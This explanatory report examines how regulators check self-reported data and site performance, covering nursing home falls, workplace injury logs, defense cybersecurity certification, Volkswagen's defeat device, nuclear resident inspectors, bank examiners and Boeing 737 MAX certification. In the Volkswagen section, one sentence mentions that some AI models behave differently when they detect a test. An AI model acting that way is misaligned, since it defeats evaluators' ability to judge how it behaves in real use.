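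The main doubt is whether inspectors visit the worst kitchens first in the day. Comparing inspections of the same restaurant at different times removes much of that problem, though an inspector who has heard about a recent complaint might still go there early. If tiredness is the cause, an agency can get more thorough inspections by limiting visits per day or sending inspectors to the riskiest sites in the morning.

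## Self-reports compared with independent records

Regulators can't inspect or audit every site, so they rely heavily on what organizations report about themselves. Researchers can check these reports against records the organization doesn't control. For example, if a nursing home reports no serious falls in a year when a hospital treated three of its residents for hips broken in falls at the home, the home's figures are wrong.

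A record used to check a self-report has to cover the same events, and whoever keeps it should have no stake in the result. For example, hospital bills can be used to check a nursing home's reports of falls, because the hospital bills for a broken hip whether or not the fall hurts the home's rating.

An organization's self-report can differ from an independent record for several reasons. Honest mistakes, such as forgetting to tick a box, should hurt the organization about as often as they help it, while lies should mostly help it. A report can also be accurate about a test but misleading about other days, because people or products behave differently when tested. Checking paperwork can expose a false entry, but detecting test-specific behavior requires measurements outside the test.

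### Falls in nursing homes

The US government rates nursing homes on a public website (formerly Nursing Home Compare, now part of Care Compare). The ratings draw partly on what homes report about their own residents, including how many have had a fall that caused a major injury, such as a fracture. Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement*, checked those reports against the bills hospitals sent to Medicare between 2011 and 2015.

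The study counted only falls that a home could hardly have missed. The resident had to have entered the hospital within a day of leaving the home and returned to the same home within a day of discharge. The home also had to have completed the form on which it should have recorded the fall. Homes reported only 57.5 percent of these 150,828 falls as falls with major injury.

The study also measured how often homes recorded any fall at all. Out of every 100 of these falls, homes correctly recorded about 58. For about 19 more, they recorded a fall but no major injury, and for the remaining 23 they recorded no fall.

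Some of the 19 may be honest mistakes, because a nurse may not know a hip is broken when the ambulance leaves. But homes had 14 days to submit the form and could correct it later, and by then the resident was usually back. Uncertainty about the injury also can't explain why homes recorded no fall at all in the other 23 cases.

Homes were much better at reporting falls they couldn't be blamed for. They recorded 94.3 percent of serious falls from the month before a resident moved in, although they had to learn of these from relatives or medical records. The difference suggests concealment, though Sanghavi and colleagues note that homes may have better procedures for admission forms than for discharge forms. Homes also missed more than half of the serious falls from two to six months before admission, which they had no obvious reason to hide, so honest error can leave large gaps too.

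An older comparison also suggests that careless recording is common. Hill-Westmoreland and Gruber-Baldini compared homes' reports with residents' medical charts and found that the two agreed on falls in the past 30 days only 65 percent of the time, according to the systematic review *The Resident Assessment Instrument-Minimum Data Set 2.0 quality indicators*. The missing falls probably reflect both carelessness and concealment, but hospital bills can't show how much each contributes.

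Whatever the cause, the published figures barely help a family choosing a home identify the safer ones. The correlation between homes' fall rates in the hospital data and in their own reports was 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Average in 2014 | Fifth of homes with the most falls in hospital data | Fifth with the fewest |
|---|---|---|
| Serious falls per 100 residents, from hospital data | 6.0 | 1.1 |
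| Long-stay residents with a serious fall, from homes' own reports | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| Homes with four or five stars for quality | 75% | 82% |

The two measures cover somewhat different groups of residents, so even perfect reporting wouldn't have produced a correlation of 1. But a fivefold difference in one record was only about one-and-a-half-fold in the other, and three-quarters of the homes with the most falls had high quality ratings.

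Reporting doesn't seem to have improved much since. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, a review by the US health department's inspector general, found that nearly the same share of falls went unreported. The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported the falls the inspector general examined. This is partly because leaving out a fall lowers the published rate, but it means that a family who picks the home with the fewest reported falls may be picking one that underreports. The agency that runs the website agreed to improve the data but has yet to carry out either of the inspector general's two recommendations.

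Nursing homes underreport pressure ulcers (bedsores) as well as falls. *Accuracy of infection reporting in US nursing home ratings* cites research in which homes reported 59.7 percent of the pressure ulcers that led to a hospital stay. It adds that officials check the data only loosely and rarely punish misreporting. In the honesty condition q × L ≥ R, this means that both the chance of exposure (q) and the loss that follows (L) are close to zero.

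Nursing homes used to report their own staffing levels, but the government has since switched to payroll records, which are harder to inflate. According to Sanghavi and colleagues, Geng and colleagues compared the two sources and found discrepancies and evidence of manipulation around inspectors' visits. A home can mislead even with an accurate figure if it brings in extra nurses for the week of an inspection, because that week's figure overstates staffing for the rest of the year.

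State inspectors already visit nursing homes, and their inspections rely partly on the same self-reported data, so these findings don't show that the homes need an outside certifier. Sanghavi and colleagues instead suggest that the government calculate fall rates from hospital bills, or use the bills to choose which homes to audit. Either change would give families better information, but the comparison can't show whether fewer residents would fall.

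### Injury logs at work

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, uses injury figures from employers' own logs to choose sites for inspection. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how well the government verifies those logs. According to Reliable Plant's *Enhancing OSHA audit process could improve data accuracy*, a trade-press summary, OSHA audited the records of about 250 of the roughly 130,000 worksites in high-hazard industries each year, or about one in 520.

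Inspectors also didn't always interview workers, the only source of information besides the employer, so they often had no independent record and were comparing the employer's log with its other paperwork. ProgramBusiness' *OSHA Should Improve Safety Checks*, an insurance-news summary of the same report, adds that audits took place two years after the injuries, when many of the workers involved had left.

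About a third of the health providers GAO surveyed said someone had pressed them to withhold treatment so that a company could avoid reporting an injury. OSHA's rules generally require an employer to log an injury that needs more than first aid, so a cut that would be logged if it were stitched may go unlogged if it is only bandaged. A company that gives an injured worker worse care can therefore leave the injury out of its log and still follow the logging rules.

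A company can lose a valuable contract because of a single entry in its injury log. Suppose an oil company hires only contractors with fewer than three recorded injuries a year per 100 workers. A contractor with 50 workers can log one injury, for a rate of 2, but a second raises the rate to 4 and disqualifies it. If the contract would bring in $500,000 in profit, the contractor has a strong incentive to classify the second injury as needing only first aid and leave it out of the log. The threshold is especially hard on small firms, because one more injury can double their rate.

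Bonuses for a low injury count also encourage concealment, as the theory of gamed indicators predicts, but the pressure can come from colleagues. If each member of a ten-person crew gets $200 for a month without a recorded injury, a worker who reports a sprained wrist costs the crew $2,000, so he may keep quiet even if no manager asks him to.

GAO showed that employers had reasons to leave injuries out and that OSHA was unlikely to notice. Some members of Congress suspected that under-recording explained part of the fall in reported injuries between 1992 and 2007, but GAO didn't conclude that the national statistics were wrong. To test that suspicion, researchers would have to match employers' logs against compensation claims or hospital records, injury by injury. Those records also miss workers who never file a claim or see a doctor, so matching can establish only a minimum number of missing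 injuries.

### Cybersecurity at defense contractors

Many US defense contractors hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret material such as technical drawings. Their contracts require them to protect it by meeting 110 security requirements in a federal standard. For years, contractors mostly judged for themselves whether they met these requirements.

Government checks gave reasons to doubt those judgments. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general audited a small group of contractors and found that they hadn't consistently put required protections in place, including strong passwords and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which the Justice Department alleged that two related companies,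 ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, billed the government between 2018 and 2024 while knowing that they fell short of security requirements. The department said they lacked security plans for much of that time and submitted inaccurate assessments. The companies settled, so no court tested the allegations, but the case shows that an allegedly inaccurate self-assessment can lead to a large payment years later.

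The US Department of Defense introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to verify contractors' security. A 2021 revision cut the number of levels from five to three and let more contractors assess themselves.

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Security requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public contract information | 15 | The contractor |
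| 2, self-assessed | Some controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor |
| 2, certified | Controlled unclassified information in defense categories | 110 | An accredited private assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Certain controlled unclassified information that needs more protection | 134 | The Defense Department's own assessment center |

The department expected 35 percent of its contractors to need a private assessor at Level 2 and only 2 percent to qualify for self-assessment at that level, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025). Most of the others handle less sensitive information and would have continued to assess themselves.

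Another law firm, Morgan Lewis (2026), sets out the original timetable. Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 began to appear in contracts on November 10, 2025. Private assessments at Level 2 were to become a general requirement on November 10, 2026. Government assessments at Level 3 were to follow a year later, and the whole program was to be in force by 2028. On July 13, 2026, the department suspended everything after the first phase.

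The main objection was cost. *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*, an article on the government technology news site MeriTalk, reports that the department cited estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessor and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two kinds of business are otherwise similar, about two-thirds of the cost would remain without an outside assessor.

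Contractors' own comments are consistent with this. According to *CMMC Pause*, the cybersecurity company Hive Systems' summary of press reporting, internal department documents covered 997 responses to a request for comments. Respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also objected to assessors' fees.

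But contractors with the standard clause in their contracts already had to meet the 110 requirements. If they had all done so, certification would have cost them little more than the assessor's fee and the work of assembling evidence. The complaints are therefore a further, indirect sign that many self-assessments were too generous. (This doesn't apply to companies new to defense work, which had never promised to meet the standard.)

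People in the industry disagree about whether there were enough assessors. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms*, and suppliers had complained to Reuters about long waits. Magna5's *The CMMC Pause is Not a Pass* (2026), a press release from a company that sells security services to contractors, claims instead that many assessors had been free for months because few contractors were ready. Both could be true at different times or places. For example, assessors with free time in the spring could still have been overwhelmed just before the November deadline.

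Davies also argued that "Compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment shows only where a company stands at one moment. This criticism of certification is reasonable, but it applies at least as much to the self-assessments the department kept.

An order of September 3, 2026 required contracting officers to remove requirements for private assessments from contracts and bids. According to National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*, they also can't require the government's own Level 3 assessments during the suspension. The security requirements still apply, and the department says it will enforce them through self-assessments and selected government checks. In October a department task force outlined possible reforms, including clearer marking of sensitive information and a narrower restart of private assessments, but the department had approved none of them by the end of the month. The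 suspension was still in place on November 18, when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee. One contractor, the head of a five-person company, said he had received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, fix any problems and pay the assessor. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that he wanted the department to narrow what needs protection without lowering the standard.

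Private assessment may continue because large contractors demand it from their suppliers. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by Redspin, an assessment company, in which only 23.3 percent of prime contractors said they were relaxing their requirements, and 78.2 percent of all respondents were still working toward certification or already had it. If certification stays voluntary, though, selection effects will make it hard to tell whether the certificate itself prevents data breaches.

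### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software could detect when they were being tested. In a standard laboratory test, a car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The software checked for signs of this, such as wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still. It ran the emissions controls fully during tests but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. The term for such a mechanism in US law is "defeat device."

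The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired researchers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on American roads. The researchers fitted portable equipment to three cars and published their results in 2014. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, had met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in the California air regulator's laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, depending on the route, and the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit on the road, so road driving alone couldn't explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions.

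Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted to the device in September 2015, after regulators said they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The device's software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

The laboratory readings were accurate, so rechecking them would not have exposed the deception. Volkswagen lied by presenting them as a guide to ordinary driving while hiding the software that made them misleading. But test-specific behavior doesn't always involve deceit. Hospital staff may take more care during survey weeks, and some AI models behave differently when they detect a test, whether or not their developer intended it.

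Even an independent laboratory with no financial ties to Volkswagen would have put the cars on the same rollers and passed them. University researchers found the excess emissions because they measured the cars in conditions that the software didn't treat as a test. Since 2017 the European Union has required new car models to pass an emissions test on the road as well as in the laboratory.

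## Resident inspectors and performance indicators in nuclear power and banking

An inspector who works at a site every day can see how it runs when no test is under way. The United States stations inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants, and bank regulators assign standing teams of examiners to the largest banks. Regulators in both industries also track performance indicators, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and overdue loans. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites both industries as precedents for placing assessors inside AI developers.

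### Three layers of nuclear oversight

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors, keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. They have offices on site and free access to the plant. On an ordinary day they might check the valves on a backup pump, watch the control room or read the overnight reports of faulty equipment. Specialists from regional offices visit to inspect areas such as engineering and radiation protection.

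The NRC uses the residents' findings in its Reactor Oversight Process, which it introduced in 2000 to replace a rating system that critics considered inconsistent and subjective. The process combines inspection findings with indicators that each plant's owner reports every quarter.

The industry runs the third layer itself. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff on loan from other plants, and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The team looks for the industry's best practice, not just legal compliance. INPO does not make its ratings or reports public, though NRC staff can read the reports.

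### How a reading changes a plant's oversight

The NRC's *ROP Framework* lists 16 public indicators, and the agency does not publish its security indicators. Thresholds convert each indicator's value into a color. Unplanned shutdowns are measured per 7,000 hours of operation, or about a year. A rate of up to 3 is green, above 3 is white, above 6 is yellow and above 25 is red. A reactor with two unplanned shutdowns in 8,000 hours has a rate of 1.75, which is green. With four, the rate would be 3.5, which is white.

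Inspection findings get colors too, but choosing the color takes more judgment. Suppose a resident inspector discovers that a backup generator couldn't have started for the past three weeks. NRC analysts estimate how much this raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, and the owner only has to fix the fault. An increase of more than one in 10,000 is red.

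The colors together put the plant in one of five columns, which determine how closely the NRC watches it. The table simplifies the rules.

| Column | Typical reason | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | All results green | Carries out the standard "baseline" inspections |
| 2. Regulatory response | One or two white results | Checks that the owner has found and fixed the cause |
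| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow result, or several white ones in the same area | Inspects more widely for related problems |
| 4. Multiple or repeated degradation | One red result, or several yellow ones | Involves headquarters and sends a large team |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC doubts the plant can run safely | Keeps the plant shut down |

The reactor with four shutdowns would move from column 1 to column 2. A yellow finding about its generator would then move it to column 3.

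The NRC now reserves fines mainly for offenses such as deliberately misreporting data or punishing workers who raise safety concerns. Its earlier fines often came long after the violation and were much smaller than the cost of a repair or shutdown. Lost production is the larger threat. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that earns $30 on each megawatt-hour loses $720,000 each day it is shut down.

NRC inspectors check samples of the data behind the performance indicators that plant owners report. An owner who misreports a shutdown would also have to hide it from two inspectors who work at the plant.

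### Why executives care about INPO's ratings

INPO can't fine a plant or close it. Its influence comes partly from a private meeting where the chief executives of nuclear utilities learn how one another's plants have scored. An executive whose plant is rated poorly has to face colleagues who understand the rating and have reason to be angry, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all nuclear plants. Under federal law, each reactor's owner may also have to pay more than $100 million in compensation after a serious accident at any American plant.

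INPO can also bypass a company's executives and report to its board. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO sent the owner's board a report that harshly criticized senior management, and the company's two top executives left soon afterward.

Insurance gives utilities a financial reason to care about their INPO ratings. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, covers damage to their plants and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. As with steam boilers, the insurer bears much of the loss if a rating is wrong.

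INPO is a stronger form of self-regulation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program was when its members only assessed themselves, because INPO sends teams to inspect plants. It also works alongside a regulator that can shut a plant down. Confidentiality probably encourages workers to speak openly to INPO's teams, but it also prevents outside researchers from testing whether a poor rating predicts trouble.

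### What the safety record can show

American reactors have become safer by most available measures. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a staff paper for the agency's commissioners, reports that events that could have led toward core damage have fallen by about 60 percent since 2000. Reactors have had roughly half as many unplanned shutdowns a year since 2020 as in the program's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. White, yellow and red indicators were 86 percent less common in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014.

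The NRC's staff attribute the improvement to many causes, including better maintenance and added safety equipment. They don't claim to know how much their inspections contributed. Every plant has had resident inspectors, indicators and INPO evaluations throughout the period, so there are no plants without one of them to use for comparison. Going back further doesn't help much, because the NRC began stationing residents at plants in 1978, only a year before INPO opened.

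Counts of inspection findings are an even less reliable guide. The number of green findings used to vary widely between the NRC's regions, partly because inspectors disagreed about which problems were too minor to record. The gap narrowed after the agency gave inspectors new guidance and training in 2015. A fall in findings can therefore mean that plants have improved or that inspectors have changed what they record.

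Owners' reports can mislead in a similar way. Bizet (2017) studied safety events at French nuclear stations and found that local monitoring led managers to comply better with reporting rules but not to take more care over safety. A more closely monitored station could therefore report more events without being more dangerous.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used a comparison group to study a different question, whether selling reactors to new owners affected safety. Around 2000, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of America's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman compared changes at the sold reactors with changes at the rest and found that safety improved after the sales, on measures including unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' radiation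 exposure. The sold reactors also generated more electricity. Safety likely improved because an owner paid at market prices loses a lot of money when a fault stops the reactor.

The size of that improvement is doubtful. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected problems in the data on unplanned shutdowns and found a much smaller and less statistically significant effect. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer significant. Together, the two studies give little reason to think the sales made reactors less safe, but they don't firmly establish that the sales made them safer.

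Neither study measures the effect of oversight, because the NRC and INPO oversaw both groups of reactors. Hausman warns that her result depends on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that an owner about to retire a reactor may skip repairs. She also had to assume that small events indicate the risk of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel when they found a hole in the lid about the size of a football. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through the crack, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the water, which was under high pressure while the reactor ran. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had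 to rely on its emergency cooling systems.

The plant's indicators were green. Leakage from unknown sources had increased but was still well below the limit of one gallon a minute. That limit was designed to catch a leak large enough to threaten the water supply, but a much smaller leak was enough to corrode the lid over several years.

Boric acid also kept clogging the plant's air coolers, and rust clogged the filters on its radiation monitors so quickly that workers were changing them every day or two instead of about once a month. A photograph from April 2000 showed rust-colored deposits flowing from the lid. NRC inspectors knew about some of these symptoms, but an NRC task force later found that the agency had failed to put the information together or follow it up. INPO's visiting teams didn't find the corrosion either.

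According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disaster by Design/ Safety by Intent #53*, the owner also knew of similar leaks at three other American plants and one in France. The group, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, argues that the task force's recommendations implied a failure to enforce existing requirements rather than a lack of rules.

The NRC also had a chance to act sooner. In the autumn of 2001, its staff were worried about cracked nozzles at plants of this type and drafted an order for Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected. It argued, partly from its own earlier inspections of the lid, that the plant was safe to run, and the NRC let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that concern about the cost to the owner had influenced the decision. The owner eventually admitted that employees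 had misled the NRC, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million.

### Fewer inspection hours since 2025

The NRC is now reducing its inspections. In 2024, Congress told it to make oversight more efficient, and in May 2025 the president ordered it to reduce unnecessary burdens. In July 2025, inspectors began aiming for the minimum number of checks that each procedure allows instead of the average. The commissioners approved a broader revision on March 25, 2026 (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026).

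The revision and changes to security inspections together cut baseline inspection by 38 percent, from 2,012 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site. NEI's *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, an article from the industry's trade association, says more than 1,200 hours will remain. Each plant keeps its two residents, who take over some of the work of visiting specialists. A 175-hour engineering inspection will take place every three years, though the staff had proposed holding it annually.

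Security oversight will change more sharply. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), baseline security inspection will fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. By 2028, plant owners will also run the mock attacks that test their guards, while the NRC observes.

The revision also abolishes the separate procedure for verifying indicators and moves its main elements into other inspections. NRC staff argue that inspectors rarely found errors and that very few of those errors would have moved a plant to another column. But owners knew that inspectors would check their figures, so a low error rate doesn't show how accurately owners would report if checks became rarer. The staff also cited survey responses and the industry's performance in recommending that inspectors spend less time on reviews of boric acid corrosion, which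 caused the damage at Davis-Besse.

The staff argue that plants have improved much more since 2000 than inspection hours have fallen. They acknowledge that they can't determine from these trends exactly how many hours an effective program needs. That is a serious gap, because inspection may have helped cause the improvement.

The commissioners can restore inspections if safety declines, and they ordered an assessment of the changes' combined effects, which the NRC aims to finish by December 2028. The assessment will be hard to carry out because the number of recorded findings will probably fall whatever happens to safety. Inspectors will spend less time looking for problems, and the NRC has raised the threshold for recording minor ones. The cuts also apply to every plant, so there will again be no comparison group. The NRC could have learned more by first making the cuts at a few randomly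 chosen plants, although serious accidents would still have been too rare to compare.

### Permanent examiners in banks

Bank examiners check whether a bank could survive losses and whether its managers understand the risks they are taking. At a large bank, a dedicated team works all year, reading internal reports and meeting managers. Examiners give the bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5 and list the problems it has to fix. If it doesn't fix them, its regulator can issue a public order, impose a fine or restrict its growth.

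Researchers have better evidence on bank supervision than on nuclear oversight, because there are thousands of banks and the attention supervisors give them sometimes varies for reasons unrelated to the banks' condition. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and its examiners spend more time on the largest banks in each. A bank that ranks near the top in one district might rank much lower in another that has more large banks. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) matched top-ranked banks with similar banks in other districts that weren't at the top there.

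Bad loans made up a 15 to 25 percent smaller share of lending at the top-ranked banks. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20 percent more supervisory time is associated with 9 to 10 percent less volatile earnings. The extra attention didn't noticeably reduce profits or growth. The main weakness of this evidence is that the largest bank in a region may have other advantages, such as weaker competition, that could make it easier to avoid risky loans.

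*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) studied a sudden loss of supervisors. In 1983, the agency that oversaw savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas within a few months. Of the 48 employees in the supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving. Only two field supervisors remained for almost 500 institutions in five states.

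Over the next two years, federally chartered institutions in the region increased their risky property lending by about 7 percent of their assets, compared with similar institutions elsewhere. This was dangerous because an institution with $100 million in assets typically had only about $3.5 million of its own money to absorb losses. If it made an extra $7 million in risky loans and lost half of that amount, its capital would be gone. The institutions in the region became more likely to fail, and their failures cost taxpayers more, partly because insolvent institutions stayed open longer.

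In early 1986 other regions lent about 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week campaign, and the extra risk stopped growing. This makes it more likely that the lack of supervision caused the risky lending. Kandrac and Schlusche also checked whether the region's oil economy could explain the lending. Institutions in Arkansas, which produced little oil, still took on more risk than those in neighboring Missouri, which had a different supervisor. Commercial banks in the affected region also had different supervisors, and they showed no similar change.

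The study is about as close as researchers have come to observing an industry without supervisors. The effect was larger than the trials of additional inspections might suggest, probably because going from some supervision to almost none matters more than adding a few visits. But these institutions had just gained the legal right to make riskier loans, and deposit insurance protected most of their customers from losses, so an industry with fewer incentives to take risks might have behaved better.

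### When two examiners rate the same bank

Many American banks with state charters alternate between state and federal examiners, usually every 12 or 18 months. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) compared the ratings that the same bank received from each. The rotation follows a fixed schedule, so troubled banks can't pick the easier examiner. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, and state examiners reversed some of these downgrades when their turn came. Banks also reported more bad loans under federal examiners.

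Both sets of examiners apply the same rules, so the difference comes from the examiners or their agencies. Comparing ratings can't by itself show who was right, but banks with more lenient state examiners were more likely to get into severe trouble later, which suggests that the stricter federal ratings were often more accurate.

The reasons for the leniency are less clear. Agarwal and colleagues found that state regulators cared more about the local economy and had less money and expertise. They found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of getting jobs there. An earlier version of their paper did attribute some of the differences between states to industry influence over regulators.

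### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. According to the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published that April, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

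Examiners had therefore found many of the problems, although the review says they didn't fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. They noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but didn't issue a formal finding on them until November 2022. When the bank collapsed, they still hadn't delivered an enforcement agreement they had been preparing since the previous summer. The review lists slow decision-making and pressure to reduce the burden on banks among the causes. The Federal Reserve was judging its own work, but the Government Accountability Office separately found that regulators had been too slow to escalate.

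In the compliance condition p × d × F ≥ c, permanent examiners raise both the chance of a check (p) and the chance of detection (d). At Silicon Valley Bank both were fairly high, but the penalty (F) was uncertain and slow. More examiners would have helped only if someone had acted on what they found. The same was true at Davis-Besse in late 2001, when NRC staff wanted an early shutdown but the agency accepted a later one.

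### Familiarity and rotation

An inspector who spends years at one site may come to like the people there or stop noticing long-standing faults. Regulatory capture is a broader problem, in which an agency starts to serve the industry it oversees. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine how it supervised banks. One employee told him that capture had set in within their first three weeks on the job.

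Regulators usually rotate inspectors to keep them objective. The NRC generally limits resident inspectors to seven years at a plant, and bank regulators typically move the head of an examination team after about five. NRC managers also visit reactor sites each year to check whether inspectors are still objective, according to a manual from NRC (2023).

Some evidence favors inspectors who are new to a site. In the study of supplier factories, auditors reported fewer violations when someone on the team had visited before. The outsiders who went to the Dallas region in 1986 also stopped the growth in risky lending without knowing the institutions. However, they arrived in large numbers, and Kandrac and Schlusche think local knowledge might have made them more effective.

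But moving inspectors doesn't change the agency they work for. If a state regulator is lenient because it worries about local jobs or can't afford enough experts, the next examiner it sends will work under the same constraints. Alternating between agencies addresses this problem better, but a bank that dislikes a federal examiner's demands may put off changes in the hope of a gentler state examiner next year.

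Rotation also loses knowledge that takes years to build up. A newcomer to Davis-Besse might have been more struck by the rust in the filters, but an inspector who had worked there longer was more likely to remember that workers used to change them only once a month.

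## Case histories of certified failures and of factory repairs

Government inspectors oversaw Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank, but in the four disasters described here, a private firm or the company's own staff had vouched for a product or site that later killed or injured people. Unlike injury statistics, court files and inquiries can show who hired the checker, what the checker examined and what people wrote to each other at the time.

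Case histories are little help in estimating how often checks fail, and hindsight can distort them. An investigator who knows that a dam collapsed will see every earlier warning as decisive, although engineers may have given similar warnings about dams that are still standing.

### Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the model in March 2017.

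Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. US law lets the FAA delegate checks to "authorized representatives", who act for the agency but stay on the manufacturer's payroll. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA had meant its own engineers to review new and safety-critical designs, but neither Boeing nor the agency classed MCAS as safety-critical.

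In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe the MCAS software as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and more pilot training. An authorized representative agreed. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

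Representatives also raised the right questions inside Boeing. One asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS, and in 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activation. Boeing didn't resolve either problem, and the FAA never heard about the 2016 concerns. The rules didn't always require representatives to pass on such information, and some may also have been afraid to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents reported "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

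In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the plane at low speed. Within hours, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

The FAA could still have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash. In one analysis, the agency estimated that, without a fix, the plane might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

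*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, concludes that Boeing and the FAA followed the established certification process but that the FAA still seriously misunderstood MCAS. This is more troubling than a breach of the rules, because stricter enforcement of the same process might not have prevented the crashes.

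Delegation alone can't explain them, however. The FAA has relied on it for more than 50 years, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Yet American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. A company's engineers may be very good at checking its designs most of the time and still fail when a finding threatens an important sales promise. (Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s wouldn't need simulator training for the MAX.)

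In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve individual representatives and manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs. The agency can also impose larger penalties on companies that pressure representatives, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing had recently paid $1.21 million to settle two cases that included such allegations. Its gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion, or about $1.21 million every half hour. The FAA also accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*.

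In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the certificates that clear each new MAX to fly, but in September 2025 it let the company resume for some planes, with Boeing and FAA staff issuing them in alternate weeks. This arrangement covers the production of individual planes, whereas the MCAS failure concerned the approval of a design. It gives the FAA a chance to compare what its inspectors and Boeing's find on the same production line.

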